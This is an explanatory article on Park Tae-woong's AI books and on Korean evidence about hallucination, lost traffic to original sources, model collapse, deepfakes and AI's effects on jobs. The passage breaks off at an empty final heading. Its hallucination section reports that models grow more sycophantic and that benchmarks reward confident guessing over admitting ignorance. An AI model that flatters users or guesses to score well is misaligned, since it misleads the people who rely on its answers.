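# Park Tae-woong on generative AI's social effects: jobs, misinformation and trust

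## Who Park Tae-woong is and how his AI lectures began

Park Tae-woong (박태웅, also romanised Taeung Park) is a South Korean technology executive turned author and lecturer who explains artificial intelligence to the general public. His main work on the subject is *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture*, a book published in 2023, within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT, and revised twice since. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Park explains how these systems work in language a teenager can follow. From there, he makes claims about how they will affect a country's supply of reliable information, its jobs and schools, and people's trust in the companies behind them.

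### From newsrooms and web portals to the lecture hall

Park came to AI from journalism and business rather than research. He earned a degree in business administration at Seoul National University, worked as a reporter at the Hankyoreh, a national daily, and in 1999 founded Intizen, a website meant to give people a single login for several online services. *&lt;오징어 게임&gt;의 현실판, 대입 사회 안전망에서 해법 찾아야*, an interview by the education journalist 김 (2022) that is mostly about university entrance, gives the fullest record of the years after that. Park ran the management support office at AhnLab, a security software company, and headed the web security firm Jamus. He was then a vice-president at the web portal Empas, the online Open Cyber University, and KTH, an internet company in the KT telecoms group. In 2021 the state awarded him the Bronze Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit for his contribution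 to information and communications.

By March 2022 he also chaired the board of the publisher Hanbit Media. It is unclear when he took that post or whether he still holds it. The short biography in The Asia Business Daily's *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong*, from July 2025, doesn't mention Hanbit, but it also omits most of his other company posts. It lists his current post as head of "Questions for All Q", a project at the Institute for Democracy, while the article itself introduces him as chair of the Noksuh Forum. *Noksuh* is Korean for "green paper", a public document that sets out questions for debate before a government proposes answers.

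Park's background is in management and communication, so his claims about how neural networks work internally are only as reliable as the research he cites. He has a good deal of first-hand experience with how Korean internet businesses adopt new technology.

Before he wrote about AI, Park wrote a book about South Korea, 눈 떠보니 선진국 ("Waking Up in an Advanced Country"). It came out in 2021, the year the UN's trade and development body moved the country from its developing to its developed group. The business-school dean Suh, in *[Viewpoint] Suddenly an Advanced Country*, a newspaper column that November, approvingly quoted the book's central complaint that the economy had grown to full size while many social indicators had stayed at a developing country's level, and that Korea needed new measures to correct the imbalance.

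Park explained the reasoning behind it to 김. Korea had caught up by copying Japan, the United States and Germany without asking what it was doing or why. In shipbuilding, batteries and semiconductors, it was now at the front with nobody left to copy, so it had to define its own problems. He complained that Korean ministries used terms such as "fourth industrial revolution", "telemedicine" and "smart city" without properly defining them in their documents. Germany, he said, had spent about two years debating "fourth industrial revolution" with unions and civic groups, and had still finished four years ahead of Korea. The four-year figure is rhetorical, since by his own account Korea had produced no definition to compare with Germany's. But all his later writing on AI shows the same preference for slow public debate over quick official answers.

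The last lecture of Park's 2024 book has a section whose heading was machine-translated into English as "A society that does not define justice". The heading almost certainly refers to a society that does not define its terms. The Korean word 정의 means both "justice" and "definition", and Park had played on this double meaning in the 2022 interview.

The interview with 김 appeared in an education weekly, which presumably reached parents with children near the entrance exam. His AI books reach general readers and schools; the first edition made a 2023 list of recommended books for young people. His public lectures draw a different crowd. On 17 July 2025 he spoke on "AI Era: Challenges and Responses" at the Jangseong Academy, a lecture series that a rural county in South Jeolla province has run since 1994. Anyone could attend without registering, and the county streamed the talk live on YouTube.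 There is no firm date for the start of his newspaper columns or broadcast appearances.

### Three editions in under three years

The first *AI Lecture* was on sale by July 2023, when extracts appeared in The Asia Business Daily's *[A Sip of a Book] An AI Lecture That Couldn't Be Easier*. In these extracts, from the second lecture, Park gives two reasons why ChatGPT had caused such excitement. One is its size. He says an arms race among developers had led to a system with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program), 10,000 specialised processors and five trillion documents of training text. The last figure cannot be right, because it would mean more than six hundred documents for every person alive. The error could be Park's or the translator's.

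His other reason has held up better. Park wrote that people previously had to learn a language such as C++, Java or Python to command a computer, and that ChatGPT was the first machine to take orders in ordinary speech. This is somewhat overstated, since Apple's Siri had accepted spoken requests since 2011, though only for a limited range of tasks. The extracts in The Asia Business Daily show that he treated the chatbot from the start as a new way for untrained people to operate machines. That is a larger claim than saying a program can write a decent essay, and his later arguments about work depend on it.

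The enlarged edition, *AI Lecture 2025*, appeared in October 2024 despite its title. The bookshop page Librairie Coréenne's *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025* has its full contents, in six lectures:

| Lecture | Subject | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where AI is heading | Six trends, from AI as an operating system to humanoid robots |
| 2 | How ChatGPT works | Pattern-finding, false answers, the arrival of GPT-4 |
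| 3 | Whether AI can become smarter than people | Step-by-step reasoning, open-source models, smaller models, monopoly |
| 4 | The risks | Loss of original sources, contaminated data, discrimination, privacy and copyright |
| 5 | How to build AI that people can trust | Green papers, ethical principles, European and American law, the beliefs of AI leaders |
| 6 | What South Korea should do | The Canadian example, public research computing, the proper role of government |

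The publisher claims that the new edition is more than twice as thick as the old, and its page references run to 396. It seems to open with a new lecture on trends, and the title of the old second lecture is now a heading inside the third. Some of the growth came from updating. The 2023 text used an example with 175 billion parameters and 10,000 processors, while the 2024 text uses Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July, with 405 billion parameters and 16,000 processors of a newer type. Park compares Llama with GPT-4, which he says has around 1.8 trillion parameters. That figure can only be an outside estimate because, as Park himself complains some sixty pages later, OpenAI has disclosed neither the size of its recent models nor the data behind them.

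The more important addition is new material on the philosophies of those who run the AI industry. Both the publisher's text and ThriftBooks' *Park's AI Class 2025 [Korean]*, an English catalogue entry, single it out. Park uses the term "unelected super-elite" for the few technology leaders who direct major AI projects without a public mandate. The philosophies he covers are longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now; effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good per unit of money or effort; and effective accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. The lecture containing this material runs from page 273 or earlier to at least page 363, so nearly a quarter of a book presented as an introduction to AI is about ethics, law and who holds power.

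In a March 2025 review titled *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*, the Korean reader recur gave the book three stars out of five. The reviewer valued the author's evident worry about society and his policy proposals, which other AI books seldom offer, but thought that the length might put some people off and that the proposals could have been more specific. The second criticism is fair, since a lack of specificity is the usual weakness of a method focused on getting the question right.

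In the first lecture, Park added a set of forecasts. He expected AI to take on the role of an operating system, through which other software runs. He expected context-aware interfaces to free people from sorting or searching for information, and AI to become a partner in nearly every task. He also foresaw systems that handle text, images, video and sound together, models that keep getting cheaper, faster and smaller, and humanoid robots in the mainstream. He wrote that by the end of 2025, software with a link to AI would probably outnumber software without one. This forecast is hard to check because nobody keeps such a count, and the result depends heavily on what qualifies as a link.

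He returned to all six in a third edition, *AI Lecture 2026*, published in March 2026. In the review *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*, the ZDNet Korea journalist 김 (2026) lists questions Park asks about his own predictions, among them whether AI really became an operating system and whether humanoids have entered the factory. 김 does not report Park's answers, but treats the operating system and partner predictions as already fulfilled. The new edition still analyses AI leaders' beliefs, now covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and has more on Korea: the state-backed project to build domestic foundation models, an alliance of humanoid-robot makers, and how poorly the country's procurement rules and school curriculum suit AI.

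The publisher says readers should come away with AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works and fails well enough to use and judge it. Park explains how AI works in the second lecture, and his warnings depend on that explanation.

### How a language model produces an answer

Judging by the headings, Park begins his explanation with the Monte Carlo algorithm and a search for pictures of cats. Each prepares the reader for one unfamiliar idea.

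A Monte Carlo method estimates an answer by drawing random samples instead of calculating it exactly. The standard classroom example is estimating pi. A computer scatters points at random over a square containing a quarter-circle and counts the share that fall inside the curve. Four times that share is close to pi, and it gets closer as more points are added. The result is useful but never certain, which may seem strange to someone who thinks of computers as calculators.

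Park uses cats to introduce learning from examples. Nobody can write a rule that separates every cat from every dog, because cats appear in all positions and are sometimes partly hidden. So engineers show a program many correctly labeled pictures. The program guesses each label, and a procedure then adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After millions of adjustments, the program can sort pictures that weren't in its training examples. Park calls this finding latent patterns. Engineers don't program these patterns in, and they usually can't read them from the trained program either.

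A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, applies the same procedure to text, training on huge amounts of writing to predict what comes next. In *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business*, the Korea University computer scientist 임 (2026) gives an example in Korean, where verbs come at the end of the sentence. After "나는 어제 밥을" (roughly "I, yesterday, rice"), the next word could be "ate" or "bought". A model gives every candidate a probability. Suppose it gives "ate" 0.7, "bought" 0.2 and everything else the remaining 0.1. If the training text continues with "ate", the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.7, about 0.36. If the model had given "ate" only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty across all that text.

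To write an answer, the program picks one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply of $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to a request $q$ is therefore a product of single steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. The program usually chooses at random, much as Monte Carlo methods do, so the same question can get different replies.

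After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well more likely. This is how a program that continues text comes to answer questions. Park covers this stage too, and it is relevant to a common objection to accounts like his, that saying a model "only predicts the next word" makes it sound trivial. The phrase describes the task without specifying what a program has to learn to do it well. For instance, being able to add helps a program reliably predict the last line of a worked sum.

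Park concludes from this that AI is good at difficult things and bad at easy ones, as people judge difficulty. Drafting a contract takes a person years of training, but contracts follow regular patterns and are common in the training text. Counting the letters in a word is easy for a person, but a model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. Park was describing the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and many of the mistakes people laughed at then have since disappeared. One reason is the step-by-step reasoning he covers in his third lecture. A model asked for 47 times 23 in one go must produce the answer without any intermediate steps. If it first writes out 47 × 20 = 940 and 47 × 3 = 141, those numbers become part of the text it is continuing, and it can easily add them to get 1,081.

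A model's prediction still doesn't show whether it is true. If the right year for a treaty appeared a thousand times in its training text, the model will very likely complete "The treaty was signed in" correctly. If the year appeared once or never, the model has to give every candidate some probability, and whichever year it picks will look just as certain on the page. A fluent but false statement of this kind is called a hallucination, and Park's first warnings about false information start from it.

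## False answers, vanishing sources and deepfakes: his warnings from 2023 and the evidence since

In the fourth lecture of *AI Lecture 2025*, Park moves from single wrong answers to what happens when many people get their information from a machine that produces them. According to the contents list published by Librairie Coréenne, he begins with doubts about the companies, then discusses five concerns of Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. Later sections are titled "The disappearance of the original, the end of the search" and "Contaminated data, contaminated results".

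Together with Park's earlier passage on hallucination, these headings suggest a causal chain. Chatbots state falsehoods as fluently as truths. People find the answers convenient and stop visiting the pages they draw on. Those pages lose readers and income, so less original work gets written. Machine-made text fills the gap, developers collect it as training data, and later models are trained on the errors of earlier ones. Each step needs its own evidence, because even an accurate chatbot could take away a newspaper's readers. The heading about contaminated data may also refer to human prejudice in training text, since the next section deals with discrimination.

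The listing doesn't describe the five concerns, and it is unclear which of Marcus's essays Park used. Marcus's "AI's Jurassic Park Moment", from December 2022, gives a fair idea of his worries at the time. He argued that language models are inherently unreliable and that anyone could use them to mass-produce misinformation at almost no cost. He noted that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had already banned ChatGPT's answers because so many looked right but were wrong.

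Park's main addition seems to be the argument about disappearing original sources. Marcus worried about propagandists and fraudsters, but a publisher can lose its readers to a chatbot without anyone acting in bad faith. The worry about a polluted web was already familiar in Korea. A March 2023 column, Asia Business Daily's *The Era of Generative AI, The Core is Humans and Trust*, warned of a "graveyard of fakes" built by site operators chasing views. As an example of hallucination, it cited ChatGPT describing the Japanese language supposedly invented by King Sejong, who in fact created the Korean alphabet.

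### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Park predicted on page 102 that hallucination would keep declining, as it had between the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo, but would never reach zero. He compared it to one side of a coin, the other side presumably being the ability to write new sentences.

The best-known argument for his second prediction is a mathematical proof by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a language model as a computable function that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as another such function. Any disagreement between the two counts as a hallucination. Now list all the possible models as $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all the possible questions as $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and construct a truth $f$ that differs from the first model on the first question, from the second model on the second question, and so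 on:

$$f(s_i)\neq h_i(s_i)\quad\text{for every } i$$

Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question, and a refined version of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but it supports Park less than the paper's title suggests. It gives no error rate, so it would also apply to a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers. The proof also constructs its ground truth specifically so that the models get it wrong. Its definition of hallucination includes answering "I don't know" whenever a right answer exists, which is not how people use the word in practice.

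Adam Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, took up that last point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They observed that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a fixed list and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so errors are unavoidable only for a model that has to answer. They gave two reasons why models guess so much. One is that some facts, like the date of an obscure treaty, appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

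Their other reason is the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of success is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, and honesty is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

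$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. Below that, it scores better by declining. The Korean site AI 매터스, in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reported the work under a headline blaming training and evaluation.

That March, the Korea University professor 김성범 (2025) had given a more everyday version of this explanation. When asked about an unfamiliar subject, he wrote, some professors will admit they don't know, while a vain one will put together a plausible answer from what they do know. The usual tests had been rewarding models for answering like the vain professor.

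OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and gave wrong answers 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The share of right answers barely changed, from 24% to 22%. Developers can therefore remove a large share of false answers, but users have to accept many more refusals. Park's claim holds for a general assistant that people expect to answer nearly everything, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle.

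Park's prediction of a steady decline has held up well. In November 2026, the ZDNet Korea reporter 안희정 described an analysis of 20 models in *AI 거짓 정보 줄었는데 아부 늘었다?*. The analysis found that invented papers and simple calculation errors had become less common, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, had become stronger. This makes it harder to rely on readers to catch mistakes, because people are least likely to check an answer that confirms their own view.

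Even a low error rate adds up over many questions. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and a student asks it 20 unrelated questions, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Halving the error rate lowers this only to about 18%. This assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster around difficult subjects, so some users will meet several and others none.

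In September 2026 the reporter 송윤섭 wrote in *AI에 속은 경험 많아* that 139 of 143 Korean managers responsible for AI, or 97.2%, had received wrong or distorted answers. By the same arithmetic, someone who put 700 questions to a system that errs once in 200 would have a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The survey therefore can't show how often the systems fail, but it does show that nearly everyone who uses AI at work needs a habit of checking its answers. The managers tended to treat AI analysis as reference material and to trust experts more.

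Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a poor check. iNews24's legal column *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing six court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that he could find them in two legal databases, which he never opened. The court fined him $5,000. In Korea, the National Court Administration proposed penalties for such filings on 31 March 2026, including making the offender pay litigation costs and referring lawyers for discipline. Without banning AI, both responses make the person who submits the text responsible for checking it, which is workable for lawyers but a lot to ask of someone looking up a symptom on a phone.

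### Whether readers still reach the source

With ordinary search, a reader who wanted an answer usually had to open the source page. An article in the Korean policy magazine SW중심사회 defends that arrangement on the grounds that search engines listed other people's pages without rewriting them and that rankings reflected what the public found useful. This account is generous to search companies, which have always sold advertising beside their results and adjusted the rankings.

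Google now often puts a machine-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of its search results. The sociologist MacKenzie (2025) noted in *The Future of Search* that users may have to scroll past the summary and advertisements to reach the links. The Pew Research Center measured the summaries' effect using the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

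| What users did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The gap is large and in the direction Park expected, but some of it would probably exist without the summaries. Pew did not assign summaries at random. Google shows them more often for full questions, and a person who asks a simple question may have no reason to open a page anyway. Google also objected that Pew's set of searches was unrepresentative.

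More recent traffic figures fit Park's argument too. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits to news sites from Google search fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The starting month included an American presidential election, which would have raised traffic, and the data can't separate the effect of AI summaries from that of Google's other changes. The data also don't show whether less original work is being written, which is the last part of Park's argument, though that is plausible for publishers who depend on advertising.

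The loss of visits matters more because the summaries are often unreliable. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common failure. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

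This is the best evidence for Park's worry about sources, but the broadcasters have a commercial and institutional interest in the result, no Korean organisation took part, and companies have since replaced the models that produced the answers in May and June 2025. The sourcing result still matters because readers need correct citations to check an answer. Better models may make fewer factual mistakes and still credit the wrong newspaper.

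An AI system can also give a false answer by repeating a misleading source, without inventing anything. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's misinformation journal, uses the case to argue that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation because no one intends to deceive. The case is an imperfect example, since a person wrote the false story and the system only failed to recognise a joke. But it does show what readers lose when they don't see the original page, where the date and tone would have given the joke away.

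The media scholar Jang Ji-yoon has a similar worry, but starts from the role of platforms. In the essay 장, in *지능화 미디어 시대의 도래*, Jang describes platforms changing from curators that choose what people see into producers that write it. This extends their power from making some information more visible to deciding what the information says. Jang adds that as regenerated content accumulates, tracing a claim to its origin gets harder, until holding anyone responsible for the damage is practically impossible.

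Park is concerned with who will pay for original work, while Jang is concerned with who is responsible for the copy. These problems need different remedies, because paying publishers would not help a reader trace a false claim, and perfect citations would not pay a reporter if nobody clicked them. Jang probably goes too far on responsibility. iNews24 also describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's wrong advice by calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and lost. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when the advice comes from a company's own chatbot, but much harder when an anonymous post has passed through several machine summaries.

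### Whether contaminated data ruins later models

Laboratory evidence strongly supports the last step in Park's argument, but there is less support for it outside the laboratory. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The quality of the text fell with each generation. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours by the ninth generation.

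Rare things disappear first because a model's output can leave them out by chance. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of real text, and a model generates a thousand words to train its successor. The chance that the rare word never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a great many facts rare enough to be lost in the same way.

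The experiment depends on throwing the human text away, or most of it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was much milder. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), examined the more realistic case in which new machine text joins the old human text instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they showed that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations $n$. Keeping everything makes it grow only as

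$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models pointed the same way.

Developers also select what they train on, and they deliberately generate some training text, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The number of bad web pages has grown. The trade paper Digital Today reports a second-hand figure of more than 1,200 AI-made fake news sites in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023, though a count of sites doesn't show how many people or training programs read them. Models have improved considerably over the same period. The general decline that "contaminated results" would suggest has not happened, and it looks avoidable as long as developers keep older human writing and filter what they add. Filtering can't solve the separate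 problem of paying people to produce new writing.

### Deepfakes and the duty to label

Park's argument is mostly about falsehoods nobody intended. Deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not, are usually deliberate. There is no clear record of Park commenting on them, and the table of contents of his 2024 book has no heading for them. The omission is striking because the book came out only weeks after deepfakes had become a national scandal.

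In August 2024, Korean media exposed Telegram chat rooms, many organised by school or university, where members turned ordinary photographs of people they knew into sexual images. Teenagers were the largest group of both victims (36.3%) and perpetrators (31.4%), according to figures reported that September in Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake, Victims Unable to Restore Daily Life*. The paper attributed this to teenagers' quick adoption of AI and a tendency to treat the crime as a prank. The number of juvenile suspects in such cases rose from 52 in 2022 to 548 in 2024, according to police data reported by Herald Business. Heavier policing after the scandal probably explains part of this roughly tenfold increase, but hardly all of it.

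These images cause harm even when everyone knows they are fake, as when classmates pass around a fake picture of a schoolgirl. The AI literacy Park teaches therefore offers victims little protection, except where it persuades would-be offenders to stop. In September 2024, parliament responded by making it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes as well as to make them. The same month, Lim Jong-in, the president's cybersecurity adviser, proposed an international body in the JoongAng Sunday interview *Build an international body to stop deepfakes*.

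Political deepfakes differ in that they work only if voters believe them. A law in force since January 2024 bans deepfake campaign material in the 90 days before a vote, with up to seven years in prison for offenders, and requires a label on it at other times. In April 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok's government promised strict enforcement and maximum penalties, according to the OECD's *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content* (2026). In *딥페이크 기반 허위정보 대응 정책 비교 연구*, the information scientists Lee and Oh objected that Korea had concentrated on sex crimes and elections and left other deepfake disinformation, such as fake news, largely uncovered. They found that other leading countries required platforms to detect and delete deepfakes.

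The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is broader. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, with clearer notice for realistic fakes, although the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Jang calls the law a starting point and wants policy to cover information from production through to consumption. That is sensible, because labels are most vulnerable after content leaves the company that made it, when anyone can crop a video or record it off a screen.

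In May 2026, four months after the labelling duty began, a harmless clip of an AI-generated fan at a Korean baseball stadium spread widely abroad. Viewers who knew the name "Cho Inseong" spotted the fake, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean Baseball Stadium Scene Goes Viral Overseas*, but foreign viewers were unlikely to have that local knowledge. *Viral AI baseball fan reflects Korea's struggle to tell real from fake* (Park Ung, 2026) quotes a commentator who said many people had still assumed that anything captured on video must be real.

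The government had anticipated the gap in December 2025, when it backed a ban on users removing AI labels and hoped to change the law in the first half of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads*. Officials had not decided whether the rules should cover all AI content or only advertising. By July 2026 a measure against people who damage or delete labels was still a bill, and the AI Basic Act did not cover individual users and distributors on platforms such as YouTube. President Lee Jae-myung told the broadcasting regulator to set a clear direction itself rather than just watch the National Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports*.

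## Jobs and education: his claims from 2024 to 2026 and the Korean data

In *AI Lecture 2025*, Park discusses work mainly in terms of the tools people will use. Three of the six trends he describes are relevant to work: AI as an operating system, AI as a partner, and humanoid robots.

If nearly all software comes to run through AI, a clerk who wants last month's unpaid invoices can ask for them without learning which menu to use in the accounting program. The partner prediction extends this to every task people do.

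Under either prediction, the clerk could keep or lose her job. If she finishes her work in half the time, her employer could serve twice as many customers or keep half as many clerks. There is no clear record of Park saying which he expects, or making specific claims about layoffs, entry-level jobs or income support in 2025 or 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangsan District in Gwangju to Host Special Lecture by Park Taeung*, from June 2025, and the same paper's notice of his Jangseong talk give only the topic, AI's effects on society. The publisher's description at Librairie Coréenne lists deepening social inequality among the book's concerns but doesn't explain his argument.

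Park forecast that AI-linked software would outnumber the rest by the end of 2025. If he meant every program still in use, the forecast almost certainly failed, because tills, lifts and payroll systems run on decades of older code. If there were 100 old programs without an AI link and developers added 20 linked ones a year, the linked programs would need more than five years to outnumber the old ones. The forecast is much more plausible if it covers only new office and consumer products.

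Business surveys are only a rough check on Park's timetable, because they count companies rather than programs, and some companies probably use AI-linked software without thinking of it as AI. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea*, an average of 14% of firms across OECD countries used AI in 2024, and 31% of small and medium-sized Korean firms said they had adopted it. Still, these figures suggest that Park's timetable was too fast for ordinary workplaces, regardless of what software makers were adding to their products.

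Park gives a scientific reason for building humanoids as well as a practical one. He writes that some researchers think a machine needs a body to be truly intelligent, because a body would let it form a model of the world. A language model may have been trained on many descriptions of tilted cups spilling, but a robot can tilt a cup and observe what happens.

In an interview with The Korea Times (2026), Park Sang-man, the head of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, described robots rolling across factory floors where people used to push carts. He said workers in those jobs saw the humanoid robot Atlas as the next stage of a change already under way. President Lee Jae-myung had likened union resistance to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century. The union leader rejected the comparison, pointing out that Korea already has 1,000 to 1,200 industrial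 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density in the world. Most industrial robots are fixed arms and similar machines, so this figure shows how familiar Korean workers are with automation but is little help in predicting how soon humanoids will join them.

### What AI exposure can and can't predict

Much of the Korean research on jobs starts from AI exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or assist with, not a forecast of job losses. If AI could help with 12 of a clerk's 20 tasks, her exposure is 60%, even if her employer has never bought an AI system.

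Estimates also vary with the method. The IMF (2025) put about half of Korean jobs in the exposed group, with higher exposure among women and younger workers. In a policy paper on the Lee government's AI programme, 장지연 reports that 9.8% of Korean workers have jobs that generative AI could automate and 15.9% have jobs in which it could make them more productive. The combined share, about a quarter of workers, is lower than the IMF's, presumably because the second method sets a higher bar for counting a job as exposed.

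To get from exposure to employment, one has to know how customers and employers respond. The OECD describes three effects. AI can take over tasks (displacement), lower prices and so raise demand (productivity), and create new tasks (reinstatement). The first two fit into a simple equation. If each unit of output takes $a$ hours of labour and customers buy $Q$ units, total hours are

$$L=aQ$$

If AI cuts $a$ by 20%, hours stay the same only if sales, $Q$, rise by 25%, since $0.8\times1.25=1$. Cheaper legal advice might attract that many new clients, but cheaper payroll processing probably wouldn't, because a company pays its staff once a month whatever the price. An exposure score roughly indicates how far $a$ could fall, but not how $Q$ would change.

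The OECD found no relationship between generative AI and growth in full-time, permanent jobs in Korea from 2018 to 2023. It found some evidence linking older kinds of AI to slower growth in these jobs, especially in manufacturing. Over the same period, full-time permanent employment grew by 2.4% and total employment by 5.8%.

The result for generative AI is weak evidence about the present because the study covers only about 13 months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Large effects may also take years to appear in national figures, as the OECD acknowledges, because companies first have to reorganise around a new technology.

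Its company survey is more informative about what happens inside a workplace. Of the Korean firms surveyed, 95.5% reported no change in the size of a department or team after adopting AI, although 56.5% of adopters said it had replaced specific tasks. In April 2026, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Experts call for targeted support for vulnerable workers* reported that AI had replaced around 10% of tasks at about 71% of Korean companies. The surveys probably asked different questions, so the rise from 56.5% may not be a real trend. Both results fit Park's description of AI as a partner that takes over parts of a job.

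Official forecasts for the next decade are harder to use. *The Labor Market Even AI Doesn't Know* (Jo, 2026) reports that the Korea Employment Information Service expects none of 182 occupations to disappear completely between 2025 and 2035. The service expects declines among cashiers and design and editing assistants, and growth in medicine, care and cultural content. But an occupation could lose nine-tenths of its workers and still exist, so the forecast that none will disappear is compatible with severe job losses.

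The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, has produced a more alarming projection that AI-driven automation will cut 256,000 jobs, over a period that is unclear. *AI-Driven Automation Projected to Cut 256,000 Jobs in South Korea*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, has "Over 10 Years" in its headline, but its AI-generated summary gives the figure as an annual loss. Korea has about 29 million people in work, so it would lose roughly 0.9% of its jobs over the decade if 256,000 is the total, and 9%, or 2.56 million jobs, if it is the annual loss.

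The entry doesn't establish which is right. The ten-year total seems more plausible, because 장지연's 9.8% is about 2.8 million workers in automatable jobs, and on the annual reading employers would eliminate nearly that many jobs within ten years. This argument is rough, since the institute may define the affected jobs differently and its figure may or may not allow for new jobs. The institute's own report is the best source for the time period for anyone quoting the number.

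### Why young workers are the main concern

National totals can hide a change in who gets hired. In 2022, the OECD studied finance and manufacturing firms in eight countries, and 23% of them said AI had reduced jobs in the occupations it affected most. Most of these firms avoided dismissals by moving people to other work, waiting for them to leave or retire, or slowing recruitment. This protects existing staff but leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

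The Bank of Korea reported a similar pattern in October 2025. According to *Countermeasures for Declining Youth Employment in the AI Era*, a former vice-minister's column in The Asia Business Daily, the bank found that entry-level opportunities for young people had shrunk in industries heavily exposed to AI, such as publishing, professional services and computer programming. Employment grew in fields that depend on social skills and knowledge gained through experience, mainly among middle-aged and older workers. For example, a senior auditor may know from experience which of a client's odd figures are harmless. AI can more easily do the junior auditor's job of checking receipts.

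This is compatible with the OECD's result. If an industry employs 100 younger and 100 older people, then loses ten younger workers and gains ten older ones, a study of total employment would find no change, but young applicants would see a 10% fall in employment for their age group.

AI's effect on jobs varies by occupation as well as age. In February 2026, the National Assembly Budget Office found that hiring of young people had fallen in routine clerical jobs with high exposure to AI but risen in highly skilled professional ones, according to Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). AI may therefore benefit young people with specialist training while making it harder for school-leavers to get office jobs.

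How much of the decline is due to AI remains uncertain. Korea has fewer people in their twenties each year, so the number of young workers would fall even without AI. In the Hankyoreh21 column *노동 종말, 머스크 예언대로 안 된다* ("The end of work won't come as Musk predicts"), Lee Kwang-suk (2026) describes a second Bank of Korea study, from August 2026, that again found more workers in their fifties and weaker hiring of young people in industries exposed to AI. Korean researchers cautioned against blaming AI alone, because companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and increasingly preferred experienced applicants.

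### Deep disruption or a return to human work

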